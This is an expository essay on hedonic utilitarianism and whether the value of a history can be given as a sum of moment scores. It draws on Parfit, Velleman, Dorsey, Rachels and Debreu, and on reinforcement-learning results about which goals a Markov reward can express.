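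Harsanyi's theorem also gives no guidance when the number of people varies. When it is fixed, the total and the average rank histories the same way, since we get the average by dividing every total by the same number. When it varies, the rankings can differ. Ten people with 80 units each have a total of 800 and an average of 80, while a thousand people with 1 unit each have a total of 1,000 and an average of 1. The second history is better by total, and so is a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living when compared with ten billion people with very good lives. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö accepts it, but notes that it depends on the further stipulation that not existing has the same value as a neutral experience, which he adopts with some hesitation. The average avoids the conclusion but has another strange result, also due to Parfit. If Adam and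 Eve have wonderful lives, the average makes it worse for a billion billion others to live as well, even if their lives are almost as good and take nothing away from Adam and Eve. Skyrms and Narens add that neither of Parfit's comparisons is meaningful on their scales, because saying that one person's life is almost as good as another's requires a common unit. Hedonic utilitarians who follow the formula for V use the total.

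## Can a value depend on the present state alone, or does it need the whole history?

Hedonic utilitarianism scores a whole history by adding up the scores of its states over time. The sum Σᵢ uᵢ(t) is the rate at which the world gains value at moment t. On day 2 of h₁, Ana is at 4 and Ben is at 3, so the world gains 7 units that day. It would also gain 7 on day 2 of a history in which Ana's days run 0, 4, 0 and Ben's stay the same, but that history totals 13 instead of 21. Complete knowledge of day 2 alone is therefore not enough to tell which history is better.

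To evaluate a history, a hedonist needs to know every state in it but not their order, as the tie between h₁ and h₂ showed. Many other values depend on how the states are connected.

### Repayment and theft

Suppose Ana starts the week with £100 and Ben with nothing. She lends him £50, and on Friday he pays her back. In another history, each starts with £50, and on Friday Ana steals Ben's. Both histories end with Ana having £100 and Ben nothing. Most people would say that the second history contains a wrong that the first does not, and that Ana now owes Ben £50, but you can't tell this from how much money each of them has on Friday night.

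A world state includes people's memories as well as their money. One Ana remembers making a loan and the other remembers stealing, so you could usually tell what happened from a complete snapshot. But memories are only evidence of a theft. Suppose an illness wipes out everyone's memory of the week and no other trace survives. The two states could then be physically identical, even though Ben was robbed in only one of the histories. Someone who cares about the robbery itself, and not just its effects, cannot express that concern as a function of the present state.

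A hedonist can accept this result. For her, the theft matters because of the pain it causes and the pleasure it prevents. If Ben never notices and the totals are the same, she has to say the two histories are equally good.

Someone who disagrees with her can try to include the past in the present state by adding a ledger of debts to every state. When Ana lends Ben £50, the ledger gains the entry "Ben owes Ana £50", which is removed when he repays her. If Ana steals £50 from Ben, the ledger gains "Ana owes Ben £50". The two Friday nights now differ, so a function of the enlarged state can rank one above the other.

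For this repair to work, the ledger has to be correct even when nobody remembers the debt and no document records it, so it is part of the history rather than a description of how things are on Friday night in the ordinary sense. Debts are easy to store because a balance sums them up, but the ledger may have to grow if someone also cares whether Ana apologised, whether Ben forgave her, and whether Ben had stolen the £50 himself. In the worst case, the state has to contain the whole past. If Ana makes one choice between two options every day, there are more than a billion possible records of a 30-day month. For this reason, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubt that scores based on whole histories are a reasonable thing for a machine to learn. A complete record also gets longer every day, so it never recurs within a history, and scoring such states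 is equivalent to scoring histories directly.

### Lives that get better and lives that get worse

The theft example concerns how people treat each other, but history may also matter to one person's well-being. In *Well-Being and Time*, David Velleman (1991) argues that the value of a life to the person living it is not the sum of their well-being at each moment. He describes two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, and after years of setbacks it ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by disasters in midlife and a miserable old age. Each moment in one life has an equally good or bad counterpart in the other. Velleman thinks most people would still judge the improving life to be better. He does not insist that they are right. It is enough for his argument that their judgment is reasonable,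 because if well-being were additive, that judgment would be a mistake in arithmetic.

He adds that nobody finishes the early chapters of a biography thinking that fifteen happy years have already added to the total value of the subject's life. An additive view suggests we should read this way, because on that view every happy year of childhood raises the lowest total the life can still reach.

Ana's days of 2, 4, 6 and of 6, 4, 2 are a small version of the two lives. The plain sum cannot separate them, but it is easy to write down rules that do:

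| Rule | 2, 4, 6 | 6, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 12 | 12 |
| Each day counts twice as much as the day before | 34 | 22 |
| Plain sum, plus the change from the first day to the last | 16 | 8 |

The second rule is a crude version of the view, which Velleman attributes to Michael Slote, that goods count for more when they come later in life. Velleman doubts that timing itself matters. Suppose we offer a politician ten years of success and let him choose between his thirties and his fifties. If he knew nothing else, he would probably be indifferent. But he would care a great deal if he learned that the later success would come at the end of a long climb and the earlier one just before a collapse.

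Even the trend in a person's well-being over time doesn't determine how good their life is. Velleman's politician might escape his years of failure by winning an election, or by winning the lottery and retiring. His well-being could rise by the same amount at the same time in both cases, but only the election makes his struggles worthwhile. In another example, ten unhappy years of marriage are followed either by divorce and a happy second marriage or by happiness with the same partner. Someone could be equally well off at every moment in both lives and still reasonably prefer the one in which the first marriage worked out, because the bad years, though just as bad, would not have been wasted.

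Velleman concludes that no formula could calculate the value of a life from the amounts of well-being at each moment, even if it used their order. If he is right, all three rules in the table fail, because their only input is a list of three numbers. An evaluation function V for histories is still possible, because a history includes elections, lotteries and marriages as well as levels of pleasure, and V can depend on all of them.

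### Where does the extra value come from?

A defender of addition can reply that we never imagine the two lives as equal. We may assume that adults feel joy and misery more intensely than children, or that a retired person enjoys looking back on her progress. Velleman answers that people who prefer the rising life do not give such reasons. They say that an improving life is better, other things being equal. But people can be wrong about why they prefer something, and in real lives improvement nearly always brings relief and pride. As with John's beer after football, Ana's 6 on the last day already includes any such pleasure, so adding value for the rise would count it twice.

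Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, tries to remove such effects by stipulation. He compares the American footballer O. J. Simpson, who went from fame to prison, with an invented J. O. Nospmis, who goes from prison to a celebrated career as a basketball coach. Dorsey supposes that Simpson does not mind having once been better off, and that neither man ever wanted a life with any particular shape. He still thinks Nospmis's life has something good about it that Simpson's lacks.

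Dorsey doesn't think an upward slope in itself makes a life better. In one example, two people spend their whole lives attached to machines that stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. One machine raises the pleasure twice a year and the other lowers it twice a year, but both people get the same total pleasure. Dorsey finds it very hard to believe that the order could matter. It also doesn't seem to matter whether a weekend starts with a great party and ends with a hangover, or the other way round. He also compares two successful sportsmen. Jack McKeon won baseball's World Series as a manager in his seventies, while the football player John Riggins reached his peak at thirty-three. McKeon's life probably rose for longer, but that is no reason to prefer it.

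On Dorsey's account, an upward slope is usually a sign of some other good, such as a long project that succeeds. Nospmis's early troubles became part of a story of redemption, while Simpson's early triumphs became the prelude to a disgrace. This explains why order seems to matter in a career but not on the pleasure machine, where nobody has projects.

This account gives hedonists some support, since it implies that the order of pleasures makes no difference when pleasure is the only good in a life. They were right that 2, 4, 6 and 6, 4, 2 are equally good, if those numbers are all there is to know. But on the same account, achievements have value apart from the pleasure they bring, which hedonists have to deny. They can still say that our admiration for Nospmis misleads us about how good her life was for her. I find this less convincing than the reply about hidden pleasures, because it does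 not identify anything we have miscounted.

Dorsey also denies that the shape of a life refutes the view that a life's value is the sum of the values of its moments. Velleman assumes that how well off someone is at a moment cannot depend on other moments. Dorsey compares two people who win the Heisman Trophy, an award for college football players. One is a player who has trained for years, and the other is a stranger who wanders into the ceremony by accident. Winning seems better for the player, even at that moment. If the training can raise the value of the moment of victory, we can include its contribution in that moment's score and still add up the scores. This ranks lives the same way as a theory that scores the moments without the training and then adds something for the life as a whole.

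Velleman and Dorsey therefore disagree partly about how to count value. Dorsey's scores can be added up, but we can't work them out from the present state alone. To score the ceremony, we have to know about the training. We may even have to know the future, because Dorsey thinks that Simpson's own Heisman victory was worth less to him because of his later downfall.

Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, try to make the score of each moment depend only on what is true at that moment. The score has three parts: the person's well-being at the time, taken by itself; a part that depends on the past she can look back on; and a part that depends on what she expects, or could reasonably expect, from the future. In one example, an actor called Val toils in obscurity until he wins an Academy Award. The toil makes the award worth more, but the award doesn't make the years of toil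 any less bad. Hersch and Weltman place the extra value at the moment of the award and afterwards, when it is true that Val once toiled.

They would treat the rescued marriage the same way, by giving the later, happy years a higher score. They therefore reject the idea that two lives can have the same total and differ only in whether they get better or worse over time. Reversing the order of events changes what the person can look back on and look forward to, and this changes the scores too.

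In Hersch and Weltman's theory, actual future events cannot affect the score of an earlier moment. Dorsey describes a physicist, Albert, who dies a year before finishing his life's work. His student Joan completes it for his sake. Hersch and Weltman say that Albert could reasonably have expected this, because he had trained good students and left them the tools they needed, and that this expectation made his life better. But if a freak accident had stopped Joan, that would not be a loss to Albert's life under their theory. They accept this, and suggest that we may be confusing the value of the project with its value for Albert.

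Hersch and Weltman say that their relations hold entirely in the present, between the present fact that Val has won and the present fact that he toiled before. The second fact makes the past part of the present state. On some of the theories they allow, the toil counts even if Val doesn't remember it, so his award can be worth more than that of an actor who never struggled, even if their brains and surroundings are exactly alike. Including the past in the state makes addition possible, but it has the drawback we saw in the case of the theft. A hedonist has no use for these added facts about the past, because she thinks that only the first of the three parts contains anything of value.

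### Which rankings are sums of scores?

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards, have studied this problem mathematically. The program usually receives one reward after each step and aims to maximize their sum. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that all goals and purposes can be understood in this way. A reward is called Markov if it depends only on the current step (the state, the action taken and perhaps the next state), not on anything earlier.

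Abel and colleagues proved that Markov rewards cannot express every goal. Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and the goal is to take each action in exactly one of the states. Suppose Ana spends Saturday in one town and Sunday in another, and can visit either a museum or the beach in each. She wants to do both over the weekend, in either order. Let a and b be the scores for the museum and the beach on Saturday, and c and d the scores for the museum and the beach on Sunday.

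| Saturday | Sunday | What Ana thinks | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | Beach | good | a + d |
| Beach | Museum | good | b + c |
| Museum | Museum | bad | a + c |
| Beach | Beach | bad | b + d |

No choice of scores can produce Ana's ranking. If both good weekends scored higher than both bad ones, the good pair would have a higher total than the bad pair, but both totals are a + b + c + d. Discounting Sunday does not help, because it multiplies c and d by the same factor in every row.

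The theorem covers three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies (a policy is a rule for what to do in each state), a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of steps. For each kind, at least one environment has a goal that no Markov reward can express. Abel and colleagues assume that the number of states is finite, that policies and rewards involve no chance, and that the discount and the list of states are fixed in advance. They also found an efficient procedure that, for a given goal and environment, either produces a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

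Abel and colleagues found goals that no Markov reward can express in nearly every setting they tested. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether each set had a suitable reward. The share that did fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, although this trend may not hold in other environments. Another such goal is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state records only the current position.

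The theorem depends on how we describe the states. If we add one entry to Sunday's state that records what Ana did on Saturday, we can give a high score to a museum after a beach and a low score to a museum after a museum. A hedonist would probably add Ana's boredom with museums instead, and say that the second museum scores less because she enjoys it less.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked exactly which preferences can be expressed by Markov rewards. They start with preferences over lotteries between finite histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. If these preferences obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, there is a utility function u for histories. We can then always turn u into a sum by giving each step t after an earlier history h the score

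u(h followed by t) − u(h).

Each score is the new total minus the old total, so the scores must add up to the value of the whole history. In the rescued marriage, the bad years get the value of a life that ends after them, and the good years get the rest of the complete life's value. This explains why Hersch and Weltman can fit so many values that depend on the past into their scores for moments. But Bowling and colleagues point out that the scores generally require a complete memory of the history.

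To get scores that depend only on the current step, they add a fifth axiom, called temporal γ-indifference. Take any step t and any two ways in which things could go on afterwards, A and B. The axiom requires that putting t in front of both multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed number γ(t), between 0 and 1, which can depend on t but not on A or B. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are scores r such that

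u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

and the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. If γ(t) is 1 for every step, u is a plain sum, as it is in hedonic utilitarianism. In that case the axiom has a simple meaning. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two histories happens, and we have to put the same extra day in front of one of them. The person must not care which one we choose, even if one history is much better than the other.

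Ana's preferences over the weekend violate the fifth axiom. After a museum, she prefers the beach to another museum, but after the beach, she prefers the museum. Multiplying a difference in value by γ(t) can shrink it or reduce it to zero, but cannot change its sign.

Velleman's marriage example has the same structure. Suppose Ana spends ten unhappy years with Ben or with Carl, followed by happy years with one of them, and she prefers to be happy with whichever man she struggled with. Scores that depend only on whom she is with now and how happy she is cannot express this preference. A Markov reward can also depend on the next state, so it could be lower when she goes directly from one man to the other, but this would not help if she lived alone for a year in between. A preference for later pleasure is much easier to accommodate. Bowling and colleagues show that if γ(t) can be greater than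 1, the fifth axiom becomes equivalent to a weaker requirement, that putting the same step in front of two options never changes which is better. Counting each day twice as much as the day before, with γ(t) equal to 2, meets this requirement.

The fifth axiom also restricts attitudes to risk. Suppose, as before, that Ana's utility for a sure total of pleasure is its square root. She ranks all certain histories of her own life exactly as a hedonist does. Now suppose a coin toss will give her a life with either 9 units of pleasure or none, and we have to add a day worth 16 units to one of these lives. If we add it to the better life, she faces 25 or 0, with an average utility of 2.5. If we add it to the worse life, she faces 9 or 16, with an average utility of 3.5. She cares which one we choose, so her preferences are not a plain sum in the sense of the theorem. No single value of γ(t) would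 work either, because adding the day worth 16 to both lives shrinks the utility difference between 0 and 9 to a third of its size, but the difference between 9 and 20 only to about two thirds. Kahneman and colleagues' axioms for adding up moments don't involve gambles, so Ana can accept all of them with these preferences.

Another option is to give each step several scores instead of one. Ana could keep separate counts of museums and beaches and insist on at least one of each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that multiple scores can be chosen to pick out any set of policies that involve no chance. Bowling and colleagues note that preferences that only multiple scores can express break at least one of their axioms. If such preferences break only the fifth axiom, a single utility function for whole histories can still represent them, for instance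 by giving Ana's good weekends 1 and her bad ones 0, but no such function exists if they break one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four.

### Happiness and the recent past

Even a hedonist's scores for moments seem to depend on the past, because the same event can please or disappoint us depending on what we expected. The neuroscientist Robb Rutledge and his colleagues put this into an equation in 2014. People in their experiment rated their happiness while playing a gambling game. *Stronger coupling of emotional instability with reward processing in borderline personality disorder* describes a later version of the game. Players started with 500 points and made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount and a gamble with even odds. After every two or three choices, they rated their happiness from 1 to 100.

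The equation, as *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* presents it, predicts happiness after trial t from everything that has happened up to then:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over the trials j from the first to the current one. CR is the certain reward, if the player took it. EV is the expected value of the gamble, if the player chose to gamble. RPE is the reward prediction error, which is the outcome of the gamble minus its expected value. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure how strongly each of these affects the player's mood, and w₀ is the player's baseline. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes recent trials count for more. (It has nothing to do with the γ of Bowling and colleagues, which discounts the future.)

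Suppose w₂ is 0.2, w₃ is 0.4 and γ is 0.5. A player wins 60 points in a gamble that could have paid 60 or nothing. The expected value was 30 and the surprise was +30, so her happiness rises by 6 + 12 = 18. Another player gets 60 points from a gamble that could have paid 60 or 100. The expected value was 80 and the surprise was −20, so his happiness rises by 16 − 8 = 8. After two more trials, the first player's boost has faded from 18 to 4.5.

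*Between Pleasure and Contentment* reports that Rutledge and colleagues compared several ways of predicting happiness and found that this combination worked best. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* describes a more recent experiment on social decisions, in which the player's reward on the current trial alone accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in happiness ratings in one study and 20 per cent in another. The past explains only part of the remaining variation, which also includes noise and differences between people.

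Psychologists have since revised the equation. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Players' happiness followed errors in their predictions about whether a reward would come, not about how large it would be. Happiness in this version still depends on expectations, which players form from what has happened before.

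These experiments show that happiness depends on past circumstances, because players who get the same result now can feel different if their earlier trials were different. They do not show that it depends on anything outside the present state of the player's brain. To update the equation's last sum after a new trial, we multiply the old sum by γ and add the new surprise. The other two sums work in the same way. A brain that keeps three running totals can therefore produce the happiness that the equation predicts, even if it has lost all record of the separate trials.

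Some evidence also suggests that the brain carries information of this kind. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* reports that Rutledge and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives signals about prediction errors, predicted how happy players were. They also found that surprises had a larger effect on people's happiness after they took a drug that raises dopamine levels, so a change in the brain changed how people felt about the same sort of results.

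So a hedonist can agree that uᵢ(t) has causes in the past and still treat it as a function of the present state. If a surgeon could put Ana's brain into exactly the state a surprise win would have produced, she would feel the same pleasure without having won, and the hedonist would give that moment the same score. The forgotten theft is different, because no change to the victim's brain on Friday night would affect whether somebody had robbed him.

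## Is there always a number to assign?

The disputes about robberies and rescued marriages were over what V depends on, and a V could still represent either side's view. Some rankings of histories can't be represented by any V. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a function can represent any preferences that obey their axioms, so a ranking that has no such function must violate at least one of them. Philosophers have used examples about pleasure and pain to argue against several of these axioms.

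### Pleasures that outrank any amount of others

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill held that some pleasures are superior to others in quality, and that people who know both would not give up the superior one for any quantity of the other "which their nature is capable of". On a common reading, he means that even the smallest amount of a higher pleasure, such as that of poetry, is better than any amount of a lower one, such as that of food. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this strong superiority in *Value Superiority* (2015). Under weak superiority, a sufficient amount of one good is better than any amount of the other. Parfit, for example, compares a Century of Ecstasy with a Drab Eternity, an endless life whose only good things are muzak and potatoes. He thinks the century would be the better life, although every day of the eternity would be worth living.

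The hedonic sum rules out both kinds of superiority. If the century is worth a million units and a drab day a thousandth of a unit, a billion drab days are as good as the century, and any larger number of them is better.

Beaumont, in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, points out that Mill's passage does not require absolute priority for higher pleasures, because it mentions only the quantities of pleasure a person could have. If nobody could get more than 1,000 units of pleasure from food in a lifetime, a poem worth 1,001 units would pass Mill's test, and its value could still be added to that of other pleasures in an ordinary sum. But then two people's lifetime pleasure from food could together outweigh the poem.

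For someone who does want absolute priority, the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that real numbers may not be enough. Write (a, b) for a life with a units of higher pleasure and b units of lower pleasure, where a and b can be any positive real numbers. The proof, which Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, outlines, supposes that some function u ranks these lives correctly and derives a contradiction:

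1. For every a, the life (a, 2) is better than (a, 1), so u(a, 2) is greater than u(a, 1). This leaves a gap on the number line between the two scores.
2. If a′ is greater than a, even slightly, then (a′, 1) is better than (a, 2). The gap for a′ therefore lies wholly above the gap for a, and no two gaps overlap.
3. Every gap contains a fraction. If we pick one from each gap, we get a different fraction for every positive real number a.
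4. This is impossible, because we can arrange all the fractions in a single list, but no list contains all the positive real numbers.

The proof uses only two amounts of lower pleasure, so one small treat that a life may include or lack is enough to cause the problem, as long as higher pleasure varies continuously.

Debreu also found the general condition for a function to exist, which *The infinite information gap between mathematical and physical representations* (2022) restates. A complete and transitive ranking has a function if and only if we can list some options so that, whenever one option is better than another, an option on the list lies between them or ties with one of them. Absolute priority fails this test because every value of a needs its own entry, and there are too many values to list.

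If we can list all the possible lives, the condition holds automatically. Dean proves this by going down the list and giving each life a number that fits with the earlier ones, which is always possible because there is another number between any two. Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences*, worked out exactly when a priority ranking has a function. Only the least important good can have too many levels to list. Suppose Ana counts poetry in whole hours, n, but food in any amount b from zero upwards. Then u = n + b/(1 + b) works, because b/(1 + b) never reaches 1. Three hours of poetry with 1,000 units of pleasure from food score about 3.999, and four hours with no food score 4. If pleasure comes in smallest units, as Tännsjö believes, higher pleasures also come in whole numbers, and Debreu's problem does not arise.

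We can't add these scores across people, though. If Ana and Ben each have 1,000 units from food and no poetry, they score about 0.999 each, and their combined score is higher than the score for an hour of poetry. To keep poetry's priority over food, we have to total the poetry and the food separately across people, then apply the formula once to those totals.

If higher pleasure is continuous, we can use another kind of number. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, gives (a, b) the score a + εb, where ε is an infinitesimal, a number greater than zero but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. No finite amount of food then adds up to a unit of poetry, and we can add scores across people as before. But V no longer returns a real number.

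Infinitesimals also extend the priority to gambles, so even the smallest chance of a little more poetry is worth more than a lifetime of good dinners. Sidgwick objected to a similar view about pain, Edmund Gurney's claim that no amount of moderate pain is as bad as torture. He answered that even cautious people do not think they should accept huge amounts of moderate pain to avoid the smallest extra risk of agony. The philosopher Stuart Rachels, in *Hedonic Value*, replies that we tend to disregard small chances, so what cautious people do is weak evidence about how bad agony is. The formula n + b/(1 + b) avoids Sidgwick's objection, but only by dropping the priority when there is risk. A 1 per cent chance of an extra hour of poetry is worth 0.01, while the first unit of pleasure from food is worth 0.5.

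We can also get superiority from ordinary finite numbers if we don't count every repetition of a good equally. In *Millian Superiorities*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz let each repetition add half as much value as the one before. Suppose a night at the opera is worth 5, a dinner 3 and a hot bath 2. Any number of baths is then worth less than 4 (2 + 1 + ½ + ...), so one opera is better than any number of baths. But three dinners (5.25) are better than one opera, and three baths (3.5) are better than one dinner.

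Riley (2008), in *Millian Qualitative Superiorities and Utilitarianism, Part I*, objects that hedonists cannot use this method. He argues that for them every unit of pleasure contributes the same value, so a superior pleasure would have to be infinitely better. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think this premise is ambiguous, because the units in one collection can contribute equally to it even if each would contribute less to a larger collection. Riley's argument does apply to hedonists who accept V, since V adds amounts of pleasure without this discount. They have to reject Mill's superiority or stop using real numbers to represent value. Someone who does not insist on adding has trouble only when the superior good is continuous.

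### Pleasures we cannot rank

Ana can spend Saturday swimming in the sea or reading a novel. She considers how much she would enjoy each, and neither seems better. An ice cream would improve the swim, so if the swim and the novel were equally good, the swim with the ice cream would be better than the novel. Ana does not think it is. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. It concludes that the swim is neither better nor worse than the novel, and that the two are not equally good. For any two real numbers, one of these three relations must hold, so no V can rank the two days correctly.

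The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that we can still compare such options. Ana easily judges that the novel is better than a dull swim in a cold pool. A long series of small improvements could turn the dull swim into the sea swim, and it is hard to believe that any one of them would make the swim incomparable with the novel. Chang therefore proposes a fourth relation, parity, which holds between comparable options when neither is better and they are not equal.

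A hedonist can explain this more simply by saying that Ana doesn't know how pleasant each day would be. If her estimate of the difference could be wrong by 10 units in either direction, an ice cream worth 1 unit should not change her mind. This is a good reply if there is a fact about how much pleasure each day contains. It is less convincing when Ana weighs pleasure against something else, such as what she would learn from the novel, because it is less clear what she doesn't know.

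If some pairs of histories really have no ranking, we can replace V with a set of functions, and call one history at least as good as another only when every function gives it at least as high a number. Suppose one function gives the swim 10 and the novel 7, while another gives the swim 6 and the novel 9. Each day scores higher on one function, so neither is better. Adding an ice cream to the swim raises its scores to 11 and 7. The swim with ice cream is better than the swim alone, but still not better than the novel.

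*The infinite information gap* gives an example in which two functions, a number's size and its sign, rank all the real numbers except zero. We could let size stand for the intensity of a pleasure, plus for refined and minus for coarse. A mild refined pleasure (2) and an intense coarse one (−3) are then incomparable, but both are better than a very mild coarse one (−1).

Sets of functions also help when we have no common unit for different people. In Skyrms and Narens's example, one option gives Peter 5 and Paul 2, and the other gives them 4 and 3. If we include a function for every possible exchange rate between Peter's pleasure and Paul's, neither option is better under all of them. But a third option that gives them 6 and 3 is better than both, whatever the exchange rate.

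But we get no advice when the functions disagree. Ana might give up the swim with ice cream for the novel, since the novel is not worse, and then give up the novel for the plain swim for the same reason. Each swap seems acceptable, but after both she has lost the ice cream. To avoid this, she needs a further rule, such as never accepting an option that is worse than one she has given up.

If some histories are incomparable in value, that counts against every evaluation function that gives each history a single real number. But a hedonist has more reason than most people to deny incomparability, because she compares only amounts of one thing.

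### Rankings that go in a circle

Rachels denies that "better than" is transitive, and his main example is a series of nine headaches. The first is an agonising migraine that lasts five minutes. Each of the others is somewhat less painful than the one before and lasts at least twice as long. The ninth lasts a day and is only slightly worse than being unconscious. Rachels stipulates that someone with a shorter headache spends the rest of the day unconscious or in an equally neutral state.

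Suppose a series of headaches runs from five minutes of agony to a mild headache that lasts all day, and each headache is moderately less intense than the one before it but lasts twice as long. Each seems worse than the one before, because doubling the time matters more than the drop in intensity. But most of the migraine sufferers Rachels talked to would rather have the last headache than the first. If all these judgments are correct, no function can represent them by giving worse headaches lower numbers, because the numbers would have to fall at every step and still end higher than they began.

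A hedonist who adds up the pain will reject one of the judgments. The intensities in this table are invented, but the durations are from Rachels:

| Duration | Pain per minute | Total pain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 minutes | 600 | 6,000 |
| 20 minutes | 350 | 7,000 |
| 40 minutes | 200 | 8,000 |
| 90 minutes | 110 | 9,900 |
| 3 hours | 60 | 10,800 |
| 6 hours | 32 | 11,520 |
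| 12 hours | 17 | 12,240 |
| 1 day | 9 | 12,960 |

With these numbers, each headache is worse than the one before, and the day-long headache is more than twice as bad as the migraine. If we lower the last intensity to 3, the day-long headache totals 4,320, which makes it better than the migraine but also better than the twelve-hour headache. A day is 288 times as long as five minutes, so the day-long headache contains less pain than the migraine only if it is less than 1/288 as intense. Eight reductions can achieve that only if at least one cuts the intensity by more than half. The migraine sufferers may be right about the first and last headaches, but if so, one of the reductions was too large for the longer headache to be worse.

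Rachels's other example has 26 lives. The first is a year of agony, and each life after that lasts 100 times as long as the one before, with slightly less intense pain. The last contains 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Each life seems worse than the one before, but Rachels strongly prefers the last to the first. He considers an argument that his preference is mistaken:

1. Three seconds of agony are less bad than a million years of mild pain.
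2. To find out how bad a stretch of pain is, we can divide it into parts of three seconds or longer and add up how bad each part is.
3. A year of agony has about 10.5 million three-second parts, so 10.5 million times a million years of mild pain, or about 10¹³ years, must be worse.

(Rachels counts 10 billion parts, about a thousand times too many, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Since 10⁵⁰ years is much longer than 10¹³, the last life is worse than the first and there is no cycle.

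The second premise is the additive one that blocks the cycle. If badness is a real number, this premise also supports some version of the first, because even very mild pain must eventually add up to more than three seconds of agony. Rachels accepts the second premise only in a version that does not mention sums, on which nothing makes a stretch of pain bad except what makes its parts bad. He finds the first premise too hard to judge by intuition, but rejects it because it conflicts with two claims he considers better supported. He also admits that we have trouble imagining how much badness accumulates over 10⁵⁰ years, and he thinks the headaches are the stronger example.

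Someone who shares Rachels's preference between the first and last lives could keep transitivity by denying one of the steps. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a related result about sequences of goods. If a complete and transitive ranking makes enough of the first good better than any amount of the last, then somewhere in the sequence, enough of one good must be better than any amount of the next. Such a break need not be large. In their numerical example, two operas are worth 7.5, while any number of dinners is worth less than 6. But Rachels finds a break among severe pains unbelievable, because it would mean that a slight increase in intensity could outweigh any increase in duration.

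The usual objection to cycles is that they can cost people money. If Ana prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, she might pay a little to trade X for Z, then Z for Y, then Y for X, and end up with X again, but with less money. Rachels replies that a sensible person who has all three options will refuse to trade at some point, even for something better. But then Ana's choice between two histories depends on which others are available.

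We could represent a cycle by giving numbers to pairs of histories, with a positive number when the first is better than the second. No history would then have a value of its own. Larry Temkin, who has used similar sequences, suggests that we could restrict "better than" to transitive comparisons and use a similar, intransitive concept for the rest. Rachels sees no need for two concepts. He compares the picture of value as a line to the picture of time that Einstein gave up, in which time is a line and any two events are either simultaneous or not.

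Genuine cycles would count against every evaluation function, and using infinitesimals or sets of functions would not help, because the rankings they produce are also transitive. The hedonist has an advantage here, because adding up pain gives her a reason to say which judgment in the series is wrong.

### Wholes that are better or worse than their parts

Rachels also asks whether a long pain might be worse than the sum of its parts. The idea comes from G. E. Moore, who held that the value of a whole can differ from the summed value of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities.

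Hurka, in *Value Theory*, discusses a torturer who enjoys his victim's pain. Suppose the pain is worth −10 and the torturer's pleasure is worth 4. The hedonic sum is −6, so the situation is better than if he had felt nothing, but many people think his pleasure makes it worse. They could give the whole a value of −15 by assigning −9 to the combination of the pleasure and the pain.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz state a condition, independence, that is weaker than additivity. Under independence, replacing one part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. The torturer's case violates both conditions because his pleasure, considered alone, is better than indifference, but replacing his indifference with pleasure makes the whole worse.

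V can still assign the torture a value, −15, but we can't calculate that value from separate scores for the pleasure and the pain. To fix this, we need a rule for each important combination, and in the worst case we have to evaluate every history separately.

We could also say that the torturer's pleasure has no value, or negative value, because of its object. Hurka distinguishes a strict view of intrinsic value, on which a state's value cannot depend on its relations to other states, from a looser view on which it can. On the looser view, we could score the torturer's pleasure at −5 and add it to the victim's −10. On the strict view, we would keep the pleasure at 4 and assign a further −9 to the whole. Both methods give −15, and Hurka thinks either can express the same claims about value.

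Hedonic utilitarians can't use either method, because they hold that every pleasure makes the world better by its full amount. Rachels defends this view, arguing that pleasures have value even when people don't deserve them or take pleasure in bad things.

Giving extra weight to severe pain is compatible with adding, though it might look like another organic unity. Hurka describes a view on which relieving one person's intense pain matters more than relieving two people's pains of just over half that intensity. Suppose the one person's pain is 10 and the other two have pains of 5.1 each. The plain totals are 10 and 10.2, which favors helping the two, but if we square each pain first, the totals are 100 and about 52, which favors helping the one. We still add the results, as we did with the function v in Kahneman and colleagues' theorem.

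### Endless pleasure and unlimited scores

The formula for V can also fail to give a number even when everyone agrees about what is good. Suppose Ana lives forever and has 1 unit of pleasure every day. Her total is larger than any real number, so V has no value. If she had 2 units every day, her total would also be infinite, although every day would be better. If her days alternated between 1 and −1, the running total would alternate between 1 and 0 without converging.

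Discounting gives her a finite total. If each day counts for 99 per cent as much as the day before, 1 unit a day is worth 100 and 2 units a day are worth 200. But then the same pleasure is worth less just because it comes later, which Kahneman and colleagues' axioms rule out.

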